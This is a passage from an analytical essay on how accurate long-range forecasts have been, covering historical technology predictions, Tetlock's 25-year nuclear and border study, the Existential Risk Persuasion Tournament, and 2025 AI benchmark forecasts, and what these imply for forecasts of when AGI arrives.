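Much of the delay could come from the passage of time. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If forecasters had kept assuming the same chance each month and nothing had happened by July 2026, the median would still have been 20 months away, in March 2028. That would account for 11 of the 16 months of delay. Forecasters who expected the monthly chance to rise as systems improved would have moved less than this because of time alone, so more of their delay would need another explanation.

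The strict resolution criteria could explain the rest. Users may have concluded that a single system could soon pass all four of the question's tests, but that nobody would bother to run them. Because recent forecasts carry most of the weight, a change in who was forecasting may also have shifted the combined forecast. Or users may have become more doubtful about AI, perhaps because systems with impressive benchmark scores had changed the world less than they expected.

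Metaculus could separate these explanations with data it already has and a few new questions. Comparing only the people who forecast on both dates would show whether the crowd had changed. If users had become more doubtful about AI, those people's forecasts should also have moved later on questions that resolve automatically, such as those about time horizons. Metaculus could also ask when a system could pass all four tests and, separately, when the question will resolve. A growing gap between the two dates would suggest that the criteria explain the later forecasts. Running the tests on a current system would show whether the delay is due to limited abilities or the lack of a formal attempt.

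## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Many AI timelines look ten years ahead or more, much further than the questions in most forecasting tournaments. People have made forecasts that far ahead on other subjects for decades, and the target dates of many of those forecasts have passed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for large collections of such forecasts and concluded that "it is difficult to learn much of value" from them.

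### Why old forecasts teach so little

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 report predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation, and it is unclear which of these the forecasters would have accepted as the test. A 1972 report made a forecast precise enough to check, predicting that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong.

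Few of the forecasters gave probabilities. Many did not say how confident they were, and the others typically used words such as "possibly" or "likely", so nobody can check their calibration.

There is usually no baseline for judging a forecaster's record. Luu, a blogger who scored the predictions of well-known futurists, found that Bryan Caplan was right every time and Steve Yegge half the time. But Caplan got his perfect score mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. To tell which of them knew more about the future, we would need to know how an ordinary well-informed person would have answered the same questions.

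Forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them, and forecasters rarely competed on the same questions.

Very few studies can show why one set of forecasts did better than another. If forecasts based on trends beat forecasts based on expert opinion, this may be because people use trends for easier subjects. Researchers could test this by assigning methods at random, but they would have to wait at least ten years for the results.

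### Scoring old predictions about technology

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and counted it as accurate if the average rating was 2 or better. About 45% of the predictions met this standard. The experts gave their best ratings to predictions such as the widespread use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The standard was strict, since a prediction failed even if seven experts rated it 2 ("Okay") and the eighth rated it 3 ("Not yet").

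About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in the other fields. The price of computing was already falling steadily in 1967, so a forecaster could do well by assuming it would keep falling.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They called another 25 innovations less likely and gave them even odds "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities as high as 5/6, or 83%. They must therefore have given the main 100 more than that. Even at exactly 83% each, their average Brier score would be 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. This may be a little unfair to Kahn and Wiener, who wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser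 still thinks they were hugely overconfident.

Earlier forecasters did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share varied by field from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%. Expertise in the field made no difference to accuracy. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. If that still holds, transformative AI will be harder to forecast than a test score, because it is defined by its effect on society.

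Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). It covered 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to world population. Mullins's team could determine the outcomes of only 435, and removed 12 of those because they had missed by more than 23 years. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, the team allowed an error in either direction of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A ten-year forecast, for example, could be off by up to three years. By this rule, 152 of the remaining 423 forecasts (36%) succeeded.

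The rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. The 1972 prediction about carbon dioxide was made 28 years ahead, so it could be more than eight years out. The concentration reached 380 parts per million in about 2006, so the prediction would count as a success although it was wrong about 2000. Mullins also found success rates of 34% for forecasts of 10 years, 34% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 37% for longer ones, but these rates are hard to interpret because the longer forecasts had more room for error. Mullins had also worked on an earlier study of about 300 forecasts, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened.

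Mullins calculated that guessing a date at random within 36 years would succeed 21% of the time. This is a low standard, because the guesses use no knowledge of the subject. Muehlhauser does not find this baseline convincing in either study.

Forecasts of military technology seem to have done much better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 1990s predictions about what would appear by 2020, and experts rated their average accuracy at 0.76. Accuracy differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and other kinds, so the average is a poor guide to any one field. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) put accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

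Part of the explanation may be that armed forces develop equipment slowly. In War on the Rocks, Kott writes that a major defence programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Some of the systems that forecasters described in the 1990s were therefore probably already in development. Software companies can release a new AI system within months, so AI forecasters have no comparable set of long-running projects to consult.

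Muehlhauser mentions one more retrospective study, by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), and says it shares many of the same limitations. None of these studies scored probabilities, so they cannot show whether long-range forecasters were calibrated.

### A 25-year test of stated probabilities

Tetlock's research on political forecasting avoids most of these problems. He and his colleagues scored probability forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

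Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject. By this definition, 4 of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were experts on nuclear weapons, and 9 of the 34 were experts on borders. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One always assigns a probability of 0%, and the other assigns every case the rate at which such changes later occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

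| Subject and period | Always 0% | Later rate of change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

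Over all three periods, the experts on nuclear weapons averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The nuclear experts were better than non-experts at distinguishing countries that would become declared nuclear powers within 25 years from those that wouldn't. They gave the first group an average chance of 72% and the second 9%, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts were also wrong less often when they put the chance above 50%, at 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues consider is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of when borders change.

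Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy in Tetlock's earlier work declined less at longer horizons than he had assumed, though people sometimes cite that work for the claim that accuracy falls towards chance about five years out. The 25-year results show how much the decline depends on the subject. The nuclear experts still had half the error of the second rule at 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third below that rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth below it at 25.

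Most forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. Someone who gives a country a 10% chance within five years and expects the risk to stay constant should give it 41% within 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for five years gave a lower 25-year probability than this calculation produces. The nuclear experts came closest to it.

Tetlock and colleagues then tested aggregation. They drew 500 random groups of each size and combined the members' forecasts, first by simple averaging and then by a more elaborate rule designed to use the different information people hold. With enough members, both methods beat the average individual and the later rate of change. The elaborate rule did better at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging did slightly better at 25 years, where the benefit of aggregation was largest. They suggest that people may have different useful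 knowledge about the next decade, while their disagreements about 25 years ahead are mostly noise, which averaging removes. This gives the invented team another reason not to extremize a forecast for the 2040s.

The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its faults. The measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters had about a minute for each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success, and the period turned out to be calm. They warn against drawing sweeping conclusions.

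Another weakness is that only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Someone who understood those three cases well would look like an excellent forecaster. Asking about the same countries over several periods produces more scores but little more independent evidence.

The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show how much a track record can depend on a single event. Experts on nuclear weapons gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. The experts' better record would not have helped a planner with the distant future either, because both groups gave about 30% within 50 years and about 40% within 100.

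### Extending trends or asking experts

The hypothetical team reached its date by extending a trend, so it needs to know whether that method is more accurate than asking experts. In Mullins's results, sorted by method, trend-based forecasts seem to be more accurate. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event had happened by the time of the study |
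|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Trends described in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Mullins concludes that every method beats a random guess, but expert opinion's 17% is below the 21% she calculated for guessing. Her test could show only whether a method was significantly *worse* than guessing, so finding that expert opinion was not significantly worse doesn't show that it was better.

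The gap between trends and experts is statistically significant, though the method may not be the cause. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964, so it is impossible to tell whether their poor results reflect expert opinion in general or just that report. The numerical trend forecasts came from three reports. They succeeded 68% of the time in a NASA report on space, 43% in a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and 20% in a report on agriculture. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

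Fye and colleagues also found numerical methods more accurate overall, but they thought experts were best at predicting *whether* something would happen and numerical methods at predicting *when*. Mullins's figures contradict the claim about experts, since only a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, the lowest share of any method. The claim about timing looks more secure, since among predicted events that happened, numerical trends missed the date by an average of 5.4 years and experts by 10.

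Costs are a better subject for extrapolation than inventions, because analysts can measure them every year. Even so, the errors grow quickly. Suppose that the logarithm of a technology's price changes each year by a constant trend plus an independent random shock with standard deviation *σ*. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data and looks *τ* years ahead, the variance of her error is

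*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second from her error in estimating the trend, which she repeats every year. If a typical shock is 15%, she gets a 90% range by multiplying and dividing her central forecast by these factors.

| Years ahead | 10 years of data | 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
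| 20 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

If a price has fallen by 10% a year for ten years, the central forecast is that it will be 12% of today's price in 20 years, with a 90% range of 2% to 82%. That range reflects the real uncertainty, but it may not be much help to someone deciding whether to build a factory.

The second term accounts for a share *τ*/(*m* + *τ*) of the variance. METR's time-horizon data cover about seven years. If they followed the same kind of process, uncertainty about the trend would contribute about a third of the variance in a four-year forecast like the team's, and about three quarters in a 20-year forecast. The formula assumes that the trend never changes, so it gives a lower limit on the real uncertainty.

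An expert can improve on a trend forecast if she knows something that the data do not yet reflect, such as a planned subsidy or a physical limit that engineers are about to reach. But she may also give this information too much weight. Mullins cites earlier research by Carbone and colleagues in which accuracy fell after experts reviewed and modified numerical forecasts. A sensible test is to record the trend forecast, then the expert's changes and her reasons, and score both versions.

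A forecaster can't tell from a price alone when a new technology will arrive. Cotra could not have worked out from past trends how much computing power a transformative model would need.

### Ten-year tests of the four methods

Tetlock's forecasters gave numerical forecasts that were, for the most part, more accurate than simple rules at both 10 and 25 years. But the forecasters had no training or feedback, so the study does not show that tracking accuracy improves long-range forecasts. The questions also differ from those about AI. Forecasters knew what becoming a nuclear power looked like and roughly what it required, because five countries had declared themselves nuclear powers before 1988, whereas nobody has yet seen transformative AI arrive.

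The same study tested aggregation over 25 years, and simple averaging worked. But its forecasters were judging dozens of separate cases with known precedents, whereas AI forecasters are judging a single event that has never happened.

There is only indirect evidence on whether decomposition makes long-range forecasts more accurate. The models in Mullins's sample include *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which simulated population, industry and natural resources together. Forecasts from models succeeded 38% of the time, not significantly different from the rate for forecasts from numerical trends. Nobody asked the same people the same long-range questions both whole and in parts, so this comparison does not show how splitting a question affects accuracy. Most of the model-based reports dealt with population, resources and the world economy, which change more gradually than a technology that does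 not exist yet.

None of these studies tested signposts. Tetlock's forecasters gave each probability once and never revised it. In Mullins's sample, 31% of forecasts based on games and scenarios succeeded, but that figure doesn't show whether watching for named events improved anyone's beliefs. A proper test would compare the accuracy of forecasters who wrote down their planned updates and followed them for ten years or more with that of people who updated without a plan.

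Kahn and Wiener's predictions resemble AI timelines most closely, because many of them were about things nobody had built. But their scoring is also the weakest, because they had no individual probabilities. Muehlhauser responded by continuing to make numerical long-range forecasts about Open Philanthropy's own grants. The ten-year forecasts Open Philanthropy made in 2019 can be scored in 2029.

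## How forecasts about AI have turned out

People have predicted the arrival of human-level AI since at least 1950, and many of their dates have passed. Most early predictions are single years without probabilities. Since 2021, researchers have collected numerical forecasts about AI from hundreds of people and scored the forecasts whose outcomes are known.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

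Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which the author gave a 50% chance, or the median answer if the source was a survey. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or for AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

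Experts made 62 of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied, and their dates often differed by fifty years. Of the expert predictions, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar spread of time spans. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added no detectable benefit. They also tested the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

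With samples this small, the experts' and non-experts' shares would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction of "twenty years" made in 2010 could still come true by 2030, even though the same prediction made in 1970 had failed by 1990.

The database probably over-represents people who expected AI soon. In his essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser pointed out that they had more reason to publish a prediction than people who thought AI was distant.

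AI Impacts' surveys allow a rough test of whether researchers still habitually predict that advanced AI is a comfortable number of years away. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 45 years in the 2016 survey, 38 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. A fixed habit would have kept the forecast wait about the same, but it fell by 27 years while only eight passed. However, the latest figure is within the range that forecasters have long favoured, so the next few surveys will be a better test. If the wait stays near 18 years while AI keeps improving, habit will be a more plausible explanation.

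### Surveys from 1973 and 1989

Donald Michie's 1973 survey of computer scientists had a more representative sample than most early surveys. The most common answer, "more than 50 years", has turned out to be correct, though it was easy to get right because it had no upper limit.

The results of later surveys depended heavily on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of respondents expected computers to take more than 50 years to simulate "every aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said they never would. Many were students, and some may have taken the phrase to include consciousness. A 2011 conference on human-level machine intelligence attracted more enthusiasts, whose median date was 2050. Nineteen experts who answered an interviewer's emails by 2013 gave a median date of 2035 and a 10% chance by 2025. Human-level machine intelligence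 did not arrive by 2025, but this is very weak evidence against their forecast, because they had given that outcome a 90% chance.

Forecasts about computer chess can be checked against a clear outcome. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. Deep Blue did so in 1997.

| Year predicted in 1989 | Participants |
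|---|---|
| 1992 to 1995 | 13 |
| 1997 | 1 |
| 1998 to 2009 | 17 |
| 2010 to 2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

Two thirds of these participants predicted too late a date for the event, although they knew the programs well and chess programs had improved steadily for two decades. Ray Kurzweil simply extended that trend, and his prediction was within about a year of the actual date.

This is one of the best examples of trend extrapolation in AI, but people remember it partly because it worked. Muehlhauser knew of no other software trend that had been as steady over several decades. A fair test of the method would also count the trends that failed to continue, but nobody has collected those.

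### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test so far from June to October 2022. Participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and answered many shorter-range questions. They first worked alone, then joined teams, debated and wrote down the best arguments on each side. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts. Even so, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

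The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the tournament's 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the institute's account of the results on biological risks, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Her figures are probably correct, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

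The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks seriously. About half the experts dropped out before the end.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

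| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasts were poor even on a generous reading. The chance of all four events happening cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the probability of what occurred was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and at most 8.6% by the experts'.

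The experts did better on every row, by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7. General improvements in language models raised all these scores, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the four factors, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would therefore count much the same evidence several times.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that facilities would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer to the truth on AI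 and further from it on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect specialists' optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of how AI would develop.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, and they did not beat the trend algorithm.

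The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so their success across the whole set doesn't show that they would have predicted the AI results. An algorithm that predicts no change would have missed every improvement on the three benchmarks.

The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions held different views about catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither side in the argument about AI risk can yet claim to have the better forecasters. However, luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions and could hide a modest relationship.

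### Newer forecasts

Forecasters had already made the same error on benchmarks. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests that included the MATH benchmark. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated it most. Steinhardt's own predictions and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated.

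But forecasters did much better in 2025. At the start of the year, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI results for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
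| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was so accurate partly because of luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, raising the best score to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so combining the two groups cancelled much of the error.

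Several things could explain why these forecasters did better than the tournament's. They were looking one year ahead instead of two or three, and they had already seen how fast language models could improve. The AI Digest also recruited them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If enthusiasm were the main source of error, such a group should have overestimated progress, but it did so on only one benchmark.

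The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members are less enthusiastic, greatly underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the top score on those problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

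The institute warns that the problems change, so later scores could be lower, though the question can no longer resolve below 33%. A reader also pointed out that there were few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five out of 15, while four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. One lucky run is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a lucky score becomes more likely when developers test many models and forecasters look only at the best result.

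The same panel's median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, 3 to 3.5 hours, also look too low. As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, Claude Mythos Preview had already passed 3 hours in May. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months after that, they would be close to 7 hours by the end of December, about twice what the experts expected.

METR may be unable to confirm this, because the matching 50% horizon would be well beyond the 16 hours it can measure reliably. If so, the panel's forecasts could look accurate because the test had reached its limit.

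The panel also predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, which may have happened earlier than forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, so on this question the superforecasters expected the fastest progress. In July 2026 the institute claimed that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters, which is still short of beating them. Dominus disputes what the scores measure, because forecasters can see a market price on some questions.

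### From benchmarks to the date of AGI

Many people conclude from this record that forecasts of AGI are also too late. The argument is strongest for the tournament's superforecasters, who underestimated both test scores and some of the causes of progress. They expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6 to 11% a year. Someone who expects AGI late because she expects little investment and slow improvement should move her date earlier when both exceed her expectations.

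A forecaster may expect AI to do very well on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away, because benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who would not be surprised by a high score in mathematics and so would have no reason to change his forecast date for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish progress that needs only sustained work from progress that needs new insights. The first is fairly easy to predict, but rising scores don't show how many insights are still missing.

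The wait for AGI depends on both the remaining distance and the speed of progress, and the benchmark record is mainly evidence about speed. The invented team expected 5.4 doublings of 5 months each, or 27 months. If doublings take 3.5 months instead, the wait falls to 19 months. But if the team also learns that tidy test tasks had made the present horizon look four times too long, two more doublings are needed. The wait is then 26 months, only one month less than the team first expected, even though progress was faster.

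The 2025 survey allows a direct test of whether people with later dates underestimate benchmark progress more. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but in this sample they were no more accurate. The group with later dates scored slightly better, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled.

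Forecasters have underestimated some of AI's effects outside the laboratory and overestimated others. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This suggests that AI has improved on more than tests, because customers were paying for it. The median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

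Whether forecasters who expected AGI late should now expect it sooner depends on their reasons. Those who predicted slow progress on benchmarks and slow revenue growth have been wrong about both and should move their dates earlier. Those who predicted fast progress on benchmarks but little practical use have been right about the benchmarks, but should explain why revenue has grown quickly. Neither group can calculate from benchmark results alone how much to change their dates.

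### The record of each method

Stating probabilities made the errors visible. The superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance. If they had called it "very unlikely" instead, they could have argued afterwards about what they meant. People can also be reasonably well calibrated a year ahead. Of the optional 80% ranges in the 2025 survey, between 70% and 87% contained the result on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Keeping score helped some forecasters more than others. By the second year of Steinhardt's contests, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

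This record contains no direct test of decomposition, but splitting the revenue forecast into a starting figure and a growth rate shows where it went wrong. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, so anyone who multiplied the given figure by expected growth for 2025 started 27% too low. A forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times from the given figure, but revenue grew by about 4.8 times in 2025. The two errors were about equally large, and together they made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9. Checking the starting figure required no forecasting and would have removed almost half the error on a logarithmic scale.

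Aggregating forecasts reliably removed individual mistakes but not shared ones. The tournament's medians were much more accurate than its typical participant's forecasts, but the superforecasters and the experts both gave the AI results low probabilities, so averaging the two groups could not have produced high ones. Similarly, the median guess about chess in 1989 fell somewhere between 1998 and 2009, which was much better than the guesses of dates in the 2050s but still too late.

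Signposts have had the least testing. The tournament asked people for their overall estimates, and its published results include no commitment to change an AGI date after an Olympiad gold medal, so nobody can check whether participants responded to the medal as they had planned. Participants could still make such plans for the questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to one, and the two groups will have learned almost nothing about who was right.
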